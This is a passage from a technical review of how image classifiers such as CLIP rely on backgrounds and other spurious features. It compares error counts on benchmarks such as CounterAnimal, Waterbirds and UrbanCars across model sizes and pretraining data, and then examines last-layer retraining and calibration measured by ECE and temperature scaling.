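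However, those percentages are shares of the errors, not of all the photographs, because background errors and confusions between similar classes together make up about 67% on CounterAnimal, which is more than the error rate. Multiplying each error rate by the share of errors due to background gives background errors on 2.0% of the easy photographs (0.321 × 0.0623) and 3.4% of the hard ones (0.466 × 0.0726). Background errors are therefore about 1.7 times as common on the hard photographs, as Wang and colleagues would expect. But the increase of 1.4 points is only about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap in error rates, so much of the criticism still holds.

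Other evidence suggests that many of the errors are near misses. ViT-bigG/14 was wrong on 23.0% of the hard photographs, but in about 70% of those cases the correct animal was among its five highest-scoring answers.

Removing the background gives a larger estimate of its effect. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) cut the animals out of CounterAnimal's photographs, placed them on plain grey and enlarged them. The gap between easy and hard photographs for a CLIP ViT-L/14 fell from 15.0 points to 8.5. The background therefore accounts for at most about 43% of the gap, because enlarging the animals may also have helped. Since 8.5 points remained, the hard photographs seem to be harder for reasons other than their backgrounds too.

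The two estimates come from models of different sizes and also measure different things. A heat map can't show the effect of a missing background cue. Suppose snow normally adds evidence for "polar bear". Without it, a model may mistake a bear on grass for another animal, while the heat map for the wrong answer still centres on the bear. The missing snow contributes to this error, but the model doesn't choose the wrong answer because of the grass, so it isn't strictly a shortcut error. Removing the background from both sets of photographs does measure this effect.

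### Background errors on edited images

Agarwal and colleagues also created COVAR, a test set that shows the same object against many backgrounds. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, including a beach, a living room and a railway track. This produced 33,000 images. They then turned, flipped, cropped or shrank the object to make further versions, for a total of 396,000 images.

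They tested 18 CLIP-style models on these images. The last column below is each model's error rate on the 33,000 images multiplied by the share of errors that Agarwal and colleagues attribute to the background.

| Model | Training data | Error rate | Share of errors due to background | Background errors per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 40.3% | 16.9% | 6.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 39.8% | 16.4% | 6.5 |
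| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 38.4% | 17.8% | 6.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 37.8% | 15.7% | 5.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | DFN-5B | 36.8% | 16.2% | 6.0 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-SO/14 | WebLI | 36.7% | 25.3% | 9.3 |

Going from ViT-L/14 to ViT-bigG/14 on LAION-2B lowered the overall error rate by 2 points but left background errors at 6.8 per 100 images. OpenAI's models show the same pattern, with 7.5 for ViT-B/16 and 7.4 for ViT-L/14. Models trained on curated data did slightly better. Of the six models in the table, SigLIP 2, from a newer Google family, had the lowest overall error rate but the most background errors.

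Background errors were much more common when the object was small. With the object shrunk, ViT-L/14 made them on 24.8% of images and ViT-bigG/14 on 21.7%. In one example, a model correctly identified an African elephant beside a railway track but labelled a smaller version of the same elephant "freight car".

The editing limits what these figures can show. Agarwal and colleagues instructed the editing model to leave the object intact, but such models can still alter an object or leave unnatural edges. ViT-B/16's accuracy was 23.8 points lower on the edited images than on the originals, and some of that loss may come from the editing itself. Not every new background is misleading, since the settings include an ocean and the classes include the great white shark. The 33,000 images also come from only 1,650 photographs, so they provide less independent evidence than 33,000 separate photographs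 would.

Attribution by heat map assigns each error to either the foreground or the background, even when both contributed. The segmentation program treats distracting objects, such as a bucket beside an animal, as foreground, so a shortcut based on a second object doesn't count as a background error. A small object covers few patches, so a heat map that spreads slightly beyond it may overlap more with the background. This could inflate the background error count for shrunken objects.

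### Waterbirds and recognition of the background

Waterbirds avoids one of CounterAnimal's problems, because the same kinds of bird appear on both backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* tests OpenAI's CLIP and also compares CLIPpy, a modified version of CLIP, with a CLIP model that its researchers trained themselves. Those two models have image encoders of the same size, but CLIPpy starts from separately pretrained encoders and builds its image embedding from the strongest response at any position in the image.

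| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on land | Landbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80.2% | 48.1% | 71.7% | 38.8% |
| CLIPpy | 76.9% | 74.9% | 84.1% | 80.0% |

The unusual background lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by about 32 points for both kinds of bird, but lowered CLIPpy's by only 2 to 4. How a model learns to combine information from different parts of an image can therefore matter a great deal, even when its size stays the same.

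In *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) found that with larger models and pretraining datasets, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy narrowed for recognizing the background but stayed the same or widened for recognizing the bird. Their CLIP ViT-L/14 classified 92.0% of the birds correctly on average but only 59.4% in the worst group. When the prompts described the background instead, it was right on 96.3% of images on average and 90.6% in the worst group. The number of errors on birds in the worst group may still have fallen with scale, because worst-group accuracy can rise along with the average while the gap stays constant.

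The proposed explanation is a theorem about a simplified form of contrastive training. If nearly all waterbirds in the pretraining data appear on water, the images that match the text "waterbird" are almost the same as those that match "water background". Even with unlimited training data, the text encoder then learns nearly identical embeddings for the two phrases. A prompt about the bird therefore works as a prompt about the background, so the model is almost perfect at recognising backgrounds and worse than chance on birds on the wrong background.

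Rubinstein and colleagues obtained more favourable results for larger models. Worst-group accuracy was 72.9% for a CLIP ResNet-50 and 83.6% for a CLIP ViT-L/14. Putting the birds on a grey background raised these to 92.5% and 96.0%, gains of 19.6 and 12.4 points. The two networks differ in design as well as size. More importantly, the 83.6% is 24 points higher than Setlur and colleagues report for the same architecture. Different prompts or pretrained weights could explain this discrepancy, which is larger than the effect of size in either study. Comparisons of model size are therefore informative only when a single study tests all the models in the same way.

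### Tests of newer encoders

In July 2026, Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 publicly available models in this way, including recent families such as SigLIP 2, MetaCLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. Besides ImageNet and CelebA, they used UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which the model must distinguish city cars from country cars. Each image has two spurious attributes, the background and a second object, such as a cow, which suggests the country, or a traffic light, which suggests the city.

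The first two rows below give rank correlations, which are 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The third row compares models that differ in size but share a family, training data, patch size and image resolution.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
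| Correlation with size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change with a larger model (points) | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

Larger models were reliably more accurate on ImageNet, but the effect of size on UrbanCars was erratic. For CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, worst-group accuracy was 72.8% for ViT-L, 48.8% for ViT-H, 70.0% for ViT-g and 78.4% for ViT-bigG. The average change of −4.2 points is weak evidence that size lowers accuracy on UrbanCars, because it combines 12 improvements and 13 declines, and many of the comparisons share a model. The task has only two classes, so a model that slightly favours one prompt can misclassify a whole group, which may explain some of the swings.

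The weak correlation between model size and accuracy on UrbanCars comes mainly from the second object. When only the background conflicted with the car, the correlation was 0.49, almost as high as the 0.52 on images with no conflict. It fell to 0.25 when only the object conflicted and to 0.16 when both did. The background result agrees with CounterAnimal in that larger models tend to be more accurate on images with unusual backgrounds as well as on ordinary ones.

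Sarridis and colleagues see data curation as a more reliable way to improve robustness. Models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for CommonCrawl-2.5B, which is similar in size and which they describe as unfiltered. They attribute the difference to curation alone, but the averages cover different kinds of model. CLIP models with the same ViT-B/16 architecture scored 61.2% when trained on the curated DataComp-1B and 67.2% when trained on the loosely filtered LAION-2B. So curation didn't always improve results on UrbanCars as it did on CounterAnimal.

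Newer encoders were not consistently better either. SigLIP 2 models scored higher on average than the original SigLIP models on ImageNet (82.1% vs. 79.7%), but their average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was lower (60.1% vs. 67.9%).

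## Counting minority-group errors after training on a biased dataset

Unlike a zero-shot model, a model trained further on a dataset such as Waterbirds or CelebA can also learn that dataset's correlations. In this section, minority groups are therefore those that are rare in the task's training set.

Ordinary training adjusts a network to lower its average loss over all the training images, where loss is a penalty for wrong or unsure answers. Each image counts equally, and few come from rare groups, so the average loss can be low even if the network relies on the shortcut. Since 2020, researchers have reached different conclusions about whether larger models make fewer errors on rare groups, partly because they enlarged different parts of the network and trained it in different ways.

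### The 2020 result that larger models do worse

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that larger models could make many more minority-group errors even as their average error fell. They studied overparameterized models, which are larger than necessary to classify every training image correctly. They used a reweighted loss, which divides each image's loss by its group's share of the training set so that every group has the same total weight. In Waterbirds, this makes each waterbird on land count about 62 times as much as each landbird on land.

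Among ten-layer ResNets of different widths trained on CelebA, the narrowest had an error rate of 25.6% on the worst group, while those wide enough to fit all the training images had error rates above 60%. The Waterbirds models were classifiers trained on between 1 and 10,000 random features computed from the output of a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18. The best classifier used 90 features and had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while those large enough to fit all the training images had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%.

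Sagawa and colleagues explain this by memorization, which here means fitting a training image through details that don't help on new images. A small network can't memorize many images, and the reweighted loss gives errors on rare groups more weight, so the network has to classify by the bird. A large network can classify by the background and memorize the exceptions, which are only 240 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds. Classifying by the bird would require memorizing every image in which the bird is hard to recognize. Training tends to find the solution that needs less memorization, but the details memorized from the 56 waterbirds on land don't help on new photographs.

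Their simulations support this explanation. They generated 3,000 training points with a noisy object feature and a much clearer spurious feature, and put 90% of the points in the majority groups. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while very large models levelled off at about 55%. When they made the spurious feature uninformative, or made the groups equal in size, a large model did best. Equal groups also helped on the image datasets. A large model trained on a balanced subset of under 5% of the images did about as well as a small model trained on all of them.

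These experiments don't establish that a larger pretrained encoder does worse, because on Waterbirds only the classifier on top of the encoder grew. The harm from size also depended on the reweighted loss. With ordinary training, the worst-group error was high at every size.

### Larger pretrained models under ordinary training

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested ordinary training on several families of network, varying depth and width. They compared networks pretrained on other data with ones that started from random values. They trained each network until it fitted nearly all the training images and averaged its error rates over the last ten passes through the data.

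By 2021, there was evidence that larger pretrained networks have lower worst-group error on Waterbirds, one of the two standard image datasets. The error fell steadily with network size and was about 18% lower for a ResNet-152 than for a ResNet-18. On CelebA, the other standard dataset, size made no clear difference, either when predicting blond hair or when predicting lipstick with earrings as the spurious attribute. For randomly initialized networks, size made no clear difference on any of the datasets.

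The remaining error rates were still high. In a comparison by Pham and colleagues, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% on Waterbirds and 58.4% on CelebA. Group DRO, which gives more weight to the group with the highest loss, reached 84.6% and 88.3%, but it requires a group label for every training image.

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) varied the pretraining data as well as the network size. They compared ImageNet-1k, the standard ImageNet collection, with ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times as many images and many more classes. The table gives worst-group accuracy after full fine-tuning on Waterbirds.

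| Network | Parameters (millions) | Pretrained on ImageNet-1k | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, tiny | 5.6 | 41.8% | 71.7% |
| ViT, small | 21.8 | 46.7% | 85.5% |
| ViT, base | 86.1 | 44.6% | 89.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 63.5% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 42.5 | 64.9% | 77.5% |
| ResNet-50, three times as wide | 211 | 60.3% | 80.5% |

Larger networks made fewer minority-group errors only when they were pretrained on the larger dataset. The error rate of the vision transformers fell from 28.3% for the tiny version to 10.7% for the base version with ImageNet-21k pretraining, but stayed above 50% at every size with ImageNet-1k.

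However, the vision transformers in the two columns also differ in how their developers altered the images during pretraining. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) points out that many of the bird types in Waterbirds are classes in ImageNet-21k. Some of the improvement may therefore come from labelled examples of the same birds, and a larger collection without them might help less.

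Ghosal and colleagues also tested the effect of the background by pasting each of 11,788 birds onto both land and water. When the base vision transformer classified a bird correctly, it gave the same answer on the other background 93.9% of the time if it was pretrained on ImageNet-21k and 71.9% of the time if it was pretrained on ImageNet-1k. The Waterbirds training, validation and test sets also total 11,788 birds, so some of the pairs probably show birds from the fine-tuning data. This would make both models look more consistent than they are on new birds.

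The benefit of pretraining depended on the few counterexamples in the training set. When Ghosal and colleagues removed 90% of the 56 waterbirds on land, a pretrained ResNet-50 fell to nearly chance accuracy on the worst group. A small vision transformer declined more slowly but made many more errors. During fine-tuning, the small vision transformer's average accuracy stopped rising after about 30 passes through the data, but its accuracy on minority images kept improving until about the 50th. Stopping when average accuracy levels off would therefore leave some avoidable minority-group errors.

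### Comparing pretraining recipes

Pretrained models differ in how they learned, as well as in their size and amount of training data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, introduced the SubpopBench benchmark and used it to compare encoders pretrained in different ways. Supervised encoders learned to predict labels, CLIP learned from captions, and DINO learned from images alone. SWAG is a collection of 3.6 billion Instagram images labeled by hashtag.

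The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The two columns for ordinary training differ only in how Yang and colleagues chose the training settings and stopping point. They used accuracy on the worst group for one column and accuracy on the worst class, which requires no group labels, for the other. The last column gives the accuracy after they then trained a new last layer on images in which all groups are equally common.

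| Encoder | Pretraining | Ordinary training, chosen by worst group | Ordinary training, chosen by worst class | New last layer on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | CLIP, OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 40.4% | 26.5% | 78.2% |
| ViT-B | CLIP, LAION-2B | 39.6% | 45.2% | 75.5% |
| ViT-B | DINO, ImageNet-1k | 63.9% | 63.9% | 90.2% |
| ViT-B | Supervised, ImageNet-1k | 51.2% | 49.4% | 80.4% |
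| ViT-B | Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 69.9% | 69.9% | 87.2% |
| ViT-B | Supervised, SWAG | 82.7% | 82.7% | 87.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Supervised, ImageNet-1k | 76.5% | 67.0% | 90.2% |

Among supervised models, those pretrained on more data made fewer minority-group errors. Worst-group accuracy for the same architecture rose from 51.2% to 69.9% and then 82.7% as the pretraining set grew from about a million images to 3.6 billion. But the pretraining method can outweigh a very large difference in scale. CLIP's worst-group accuracy was 43 points below SWAG's, although their pretraining sets were similar in size, and 24 points below DINO's, although CLIP was pretrained on over a thousand times as many images.

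Small differences in the table mean little because results vary between training runs. In the main benchmark, a supervised ResNet-50 with ordinary training averaged 69.1% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. This kind of variation cannot easily explain the large gap between CLIP and the other encoders.

Unsuitable fine-tuning settings might explain part of CLIP's disadvantage on Waterbirds. The published learning-rate search covers 0.0001 to 0.01 for ResNets and lists no separate range for vision transformers. If those rates were too high for CLIP, fine-tuning could have damaged its features, as Kumar and colleagues found on other datasets. CLIP's lower accuracy even with a new last layer is consistent with this. CLIP also had no disadvantage on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, where its two versions scored 42.2% and 49.2% and the other ViT-B encoders scored between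 40.4% and 48.7%. So the Waterbirds result does not show how CLIP ranks against other pretraining recipes in general.

*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) introduced a new version of Waterbirds, made with backgrounds that contain no birds, and CLIP was also the weakest encoder there. Worst-group accuracy was 50.7% for CLIP, 73.3% for a supervised vision transformer, 80.0% for DINO and 96.7% for DINOv2, a successor to DINO with a much larger pretraining set. DINOv2 differs from DINO in both training recipe and data, so the gap between them can't be attributed to either alone. But DINOv2 was pretrained on fewer images than CLIP and still did far better, which again suggests that the amount of data isn't decisive. These rankings may not carry over to fully fine-tuned models.

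Balasubramanian and colleagues then selected the ten parts of each network that responded most to location without also identifying birds. They replaced each part's output with its average over the dataset, which removes any information it carries about a particular image. Worst-group accuracy rose to 74.4% for CLIP. The increase was smaller for DINOv2, which reached 97.8% and had few errors left to correct. This is fairly direct evidence that information about location caused many of CLIP's errors.

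### Retraining the last layer

The improvement from a new last layer in SubpopBench helps locate the source of the errors. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed this method, deep feature reweighting. A developer trains the network as usual, discards its last layer, and keeps the encoder fixed. The developer then fits a logistic regression to the encoder's features for held-out images in which every group is equally common. To make the result more stable, Izmailov and colleagues average ten such classifiers, each fitted to a different balanced sample.

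The encoder doesn't change at this stage, so it can't learn anything new about birds. Yet the method raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.8% to 91.1%. The encoder's features must already have contained enough information about the bird to classify most of the images that the original network got wrong.

Suppose, as in the first section, that the bird in a photograph contributes a gap of 2 towards "waterbird" and the forest contributes 5 towards "landbird". If a new last layer gives the background a fifth of its former weight, the forest contributes only 1, and the network predicts "waterbird" by a gap of 1. The features still describe the background just as well. In one test, Izmailov and colleagues fitted a classifier to predict the background from a network's features, and it was 91.4% accurate on its worst group.

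They also tested whether group DRO produces better features or only a better last layer. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.6%, and replacing its last layer left this almost unchanged at 90.0%. Once both networks had a new last layer, the one with ordinary training did slightly better. Results on the other datasets were similar, so most of the benefit of group DRO seems to come from how the last layer weights the features.

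Pretrained encoders contained much of the information about the birds before any training on Waterbirds. In experiments by Izmailov and colleagues, a ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet reached 88.2% with a new last layer, compared with 92.9% when its encoder was also trained on Waterbirds. For ConvNeXt Large, a bigger network pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. The team concludes that Waterbirds is a poor test of how well a network learns features from biased data, since a strong pretrained encoder hardly needs to learn any.

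Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA. With a new last layer, worst-group accuracy rose almost linearly with average accuracy, and the best networks reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. With ordinary training, the relationship was much weaker. A ResNet-101 with 95.45% average accuracy had the highest worst-group accuracy on CelebA, at only 51%. The much larger ConvNeXt XLarge had a higher average accuracy, 96.2%, but a lower worst-group accuracy. Better encoders therefore contain better information about the object, but ordinary training on biased data doesn't reliably use it to reduce minority-group errors.

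A balanced last layer can also increase the total number of errors. In SubpopBench, it raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 62.6% to 90.4% but lowered average accuracy from 95.1% to 91.9%. On the 19,962 test images, that means about 50 fewer errors among the 180 blond men and nearly 700 more among everyone else. The correlation between gender and hair colour also holds in CelebA's test set, where only 2.3% of the men are blond, so a classifier that stops using gender loses a cue that is usually right. On Waterbirds, where each kind of bird is equally common on both backgrounds at test time, the new last layer also raised average accuracy, from 84.1% to 92.3%.

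### Why pretraining leaves a bias in place

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to kinds of input missing from the task's data, but does not correct a bias within those data.

They prove this for logistic regression. The model has a list of weights w, and gradient descent adjusts them to minimise the sum of log(1 + exp(−y w·x)) over training examples with inputs x and labels y of 1 or −1. The proof assumes that the training inputs all lie in a subspace W, which means that some kinds of variation never occur in the training data, and that the loss has a minimum. With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent then arrives at the weights

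ŵ = w* + P w_init.

Here w* lies in W and depends only on the training data. The vector w_init holds the starting weights, which may come from pretraining, and P keeps only the component of w_init orthogonal to W.

The result holds because each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a weighted sum of training inputs. These inputs all lie in W, so no step can change the part of the weights perpendicular to W. Within W, the loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, so training reaches the same w* from any starting point.

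Suppose the inputs have three features, which measure the bird, the background and how dark the photograph is. All the training photographs show full daylight, so the third feature is always zero. One model starts from pretrained weights of 2, 0 and 0, so it ignores the background and the lighting. Another starts from 0, 3 and 1. After training, both have the same weights on the bird and the background, perhaps 1 and 2.5, but the pretrained model's weight on darkness is still 0 and the other's is still 1. The pretrained model will do better on night photographs because the lighting doesn't affect its predictions. It has no advantage on waterbirds on land, because both models now give the background the same weight.

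A deep network doesn't meet these conditions. Its loss can have many low points, developers often stop training early, and pretraining shapes the features as well as the weights on them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore tested the idea experimentally, using a measure called effective robustness. Among models trained only on the task, accuracy on the original test set usually predicts accuracy on a changed test set closely. Effective robustness is how far a pretrained model's accuracy on the changed set exceeds that prediction.

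The study made four altered versions of ImageNet and fine-tuned two pretrained vision transformers, including CLIP, in three ways. In one version, a colour tint matched the label in training but not in testing. In another, the classes became more or less common at test time. Everything in these two test sets could also have appeared in training, and the pretrained models had close to zero effective robustness. Making the tint a stronger or weaker cue didn't change this. The other two versions introduced unfamiliar tints or upside-down images at test time, and pretraining helped substantially on both.

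A similar pattern appeared in existing test sets. A trained classifier split two of them, one of sketches and one of paintings, cartoons and similar images, into pictures that could pass for ImageNet photographs and pictures that could not. Across 55 pretrained models, effective robustness was much higher on the pictures that looked unlike ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs similar to the original, no model gained more than 1.8 points of effective robustness, although the largest had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion image-text pairs.

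Pretraining can reduce the number of minority-group errors by making a model more accurate overall, even if its effective robustness is zero. Suppose models trained only on the task reach 60% accuracy on the minority group when their average accuracy is 90%, and 70% when their average is 95%. A pretrained model with an average of 95% and a minority-group accuracy of 70% has no effective robustness, but it makes a quarter fewer minority-group errors than a model with an average of 90%.

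The large gains on Waterbirds seem to contradict the rule, since the training set contains some waterbirds on land. Cohen-Wang and colleagues discuss a similar case in language models, where pretraining helps a model generalise from a few counterexamples, and they count this as extrapolation. The experiment in which Ghosal and colleagues removed most of the counterexamples fits this reading. With only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, most test images in that group will differ noticeably from all of them.

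CelebA has 1,387 training images of blond men, so a model has less need to extrapolate, and pretraining and size seem to help less there. Pham and colleagues found no benefit from larger pretrained networks, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found very little effective robustness in a CLIP model they fine-tuned on the full dataset. Still, the boundary between a bias and a failure to extrapolate isn't sharp, and the rule is hard to refute if any improvement on a rare group can count as extrapolation.

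### Correcting the training data

If pretraining and bias correction address different failures, combining them should help more than either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on satellite images that included later years and regions rare in the training data. They compared ResNet-50s trained from scratch with versions that used CLIP pretraining, a new last layer trained on balanced data, or both. The combination gave the highest effective robustness. Pretraining and the new last layer corrected errors on mostly different images, and the combined model classified most of both sets correctly.

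Pretraining may also reduce the number of images needed to correct a bias. For hair colour classification, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took photographs of women from CelebA and edited a copy of each to show the opposite hair colour. The two versions were otherwise identical, so age, hairstyle and other attributes could not predict the label. A CLIP model fine-tuned on just 64 of these images was more robust than the same model fine-tuned on all 162,770 CelebA training images, and its accuracy was also high. Models trained from scratch on edited images were robust too, but needed many more of them to reach comparable accuracy.

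The edited set contained no men, but success was measured partly by accuracy on blond men. The pretrained model therefore had to extrapolate from women to men, and it did so better than models trained from scratch. This is one case study on one attribute, and the approach requires knowing which feature to edit and being able to leave the others unchanged. Balancing the number of images in each group was less effective.

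Later work has tested correction methods under harder conditions. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, re-implemented group DRO, last-layer retraining and three methods that use explanations of a network's decisions. They used small datasets with a very strong spurious correlation, and left the correlation in the validation images, which developers use to choose training settings. Earlier studies often had plenty of minority images for choosing these settings. Delzer and Bender also ran the methods that need group labels twice, once with true labels and once with labels from an automated tool that groups images by the features the network relied on.

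The explanation-based methods generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which alters images until the network's prediction changes and adds them to the training data. Bender also led the work that introduced this method, so a test by an independent group would be stronger evidence. The automated tool performed poorly on complex features and very small groups, a serious limitation because labelling groups by hand is often impractical.

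Delzer and Bender also found that a shortage of minority images in the validation set made the choice of training settings unreliable. Yang and colleagues had found that when they chose the settings and stopping point with the highest overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy was on average 18.6 points below the best available on CelebA and 7.2 points below on Waterbirds. Choosing by worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels, reduced these gaps to 5.0 and 0.8 points.

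## Checking whether overall confidence is calibrated

The error counts so far don't measure confidence. Several studies have found that large pretrained models are also better calibrated than older networks. But nearly all of these studies measure calibration over a whole test set, usually ImageNet or a variant of it, and this can hide overconfidence in a minority group.

### Overconfidence in the networks of 2017

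Concern about modern networks' confidence goes back to Guo and colleagues, who compared LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet. They tested both on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate but far too confident, with an ECE of 0.165 versus LeNet's 0.049. ECE also rose substantially as ResNets became deeper or wider.

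Guo and colleagues think the training loss may explain this overconfidence, though they say they can't claim causality. Networks are usually trained to minimise the negative log-likelihood, the average of −log(p) over the training images, where p is the softmax score of the correct class. A network that already classifies nearly all of those images correctly can still lower this loss by enlarging its logits. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99, for example, cuts an image's loss from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing the answer. A larger network can raise its confidence further, and the extra confidence carries over to new images, including some that it gets wrong. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the negative log-likelihood on them got worse.

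If overfitting is the main cause of overconfidence, pretraining should help. In the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning*, Wang (2023) observes that large networks easily become overconfident when training data are scarce, and that pretraining may reduce this kind of overfitting.

Guo and colleagues also found that temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax, removes most of the overconfidence. Confidence falls when T is above 1 and rises when it is below 1. The order of the logits doesn't change, so the predicted label stays the same. The evaluator picks the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out images. This reduced the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet from 0.165 to 0.013, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 0.055 to 0.019. Giving each class its own scaling factor led to almost the same solution, so most of the miscalibration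 seems to have been a general excess of confidence.

### Newer families of model

Four years later, high accuracy no longer went with poor calibration. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared several model families on ImageNet. These included vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, which lack the convolutional layers of a ResNet, and BiT, a set of ResNets pretrained on large labelled collections. ResNeXt-WSL was pretrained on hashtags and SimCLR on unlabelled images, while AlexNet, from 2012, represented older networks. All of these were also trained on ImageNet's labels, whereas CLIP classified the images zero-shot.

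Vision transformers, MLP-Mixer and BiT were more accurate and better calibrated than the older networks, and CLIP was well calibrated for its accuracy. The newest architectures kept their calibration advantage after temperature scaling, so it didn't come only from better average confidence.

Within most families, larger models had slightly higher ECE on ordinary ImageNet photographs. In one comparison, a vision transformer had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 0.010, while a larger one had 11.8% and 0.017. The trend reversed for most families on ImageNet-C, which adds blur, pixelation and other corruptions at five levels of severity. ECE generally rose with severity, but more slowly for larger models. This is the best evidence in the study that size improves calibration on unfamiliar images.

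The amount of pretraining data made no consistent difference to calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the ECE of a ResNet-50 was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. For a larger ResNet, it was 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236. They then varied the number of images with the number of training steps held constant, and again found no significant effect. Longer pretraining did have a significant effect, cutting the larger ResNet's error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% and raising its ECE from 0.019 to 0.028.

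The small increase in ECE with size depends on how ECE is calculated. Sampling noise inflates ECE less for accurate models than for inaccurate ones, and the inflation grows with the number of bins. Among the BiT models, changing the number of bins alone reversed the relationship between accuracy and ECE.

The study also provides little evidence about scale in CLIP because it included only two CLIP models, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/32, both small. The experiments on pretraining data used BiT models fine-tuned on ImageNet, so they don't show whether more image-text pairs would improve a zero-shot model's calibration.

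### CLIP models from different training sources

*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) tested many more models: 84 zero-shot CLIP models, 44 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, and 127 other ImageNet classifiers. Zero-shot CLIP models were not consistently better calibrated than the rest. Their calibration depended on the source and amount of training data, and those trained on LAION-80M, a subset of 80 million pairs, were clearly worse calibrated than standard networks trained only on ImageNet. The favourable result from 2021 came from models trained on OpenAI's own data.

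Temperature scaling improved the calibration of zero-shot CLIP. It was then better calibrated than other models with similar accuracy, both on ImageNet and on its variants, even though the temperature was fitted on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, scaling lowered the calibration error of CLIP models but did not clearly improve the others.

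Some of their results let us compare two model sizes directly. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE) on variants of ImageNet before and after temperature scaling. MetaCLIP-400M and DFN-2B are curated datasets.

| Training data | ViT-B/16, before | ViT-B/16, after | ViT-L/14, before | ViT-L/14, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| LAION-2B | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
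| MetaCLIP-400M | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| DFN-2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

After scaling, the larger model had a lower ECE for three of the four collections, by 0.01 to 0.03. For LAION-400M, the larger model's ECE was slightly higher after scaling and 0.04 higher before it. Tu and colleagues give only two decimal places, so a difference of 0.01 may mean little. Using five times as much LAION data made no difference for ViT-B/16 and a small difference for ViT-L/14.

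Curation lowered error rates without a matching gain in calibration. ViT-B/16 was more accurate when trained on DFN-2B than on LAION-2B (70% vs. 64%), but its ECE after scaling was higher. Training on DFN-2B also led to far fewer errors on CounterAnimal's hard photographs than training on LAION-2B. ViTamin-L, a newer image-text model, is an extreme case. It was more accurate than a CLIP ViT-L/14 (79% vs. 72%), but its ECE after scaling was much higher (0.17 vs. 0.05).

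Fitting a temperature requires labelled images, which users of a zero-shot model may not have. Levine, Pikus and colleagues therefore fitted one temperature per CLIP model on ImageNet and reused it on three other datasets, with 10, 100 and 397 classes and different prompts (*Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, 2023). This lowered average ECE from 0.032–0.047 to 0.024–0.030 for four models trained on LAION-2B, from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14. ECE did not improve steadily with model size. Fitting a separate temperature on each dataset brought average ECE below 0.01.

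The best temperatures for the two models Levine and colleagues plotted were about 1.55 and 1.35, so both models were overconfident at the standard logit scale of 100. A temperature of 1.55 would lower the confidence in the first section's zero-shot example from 0.95 to 0.87. Levine and colleagues did not test a two-class task, so it is unclear how well a temperature from ImageNet would suit Waterbirds.

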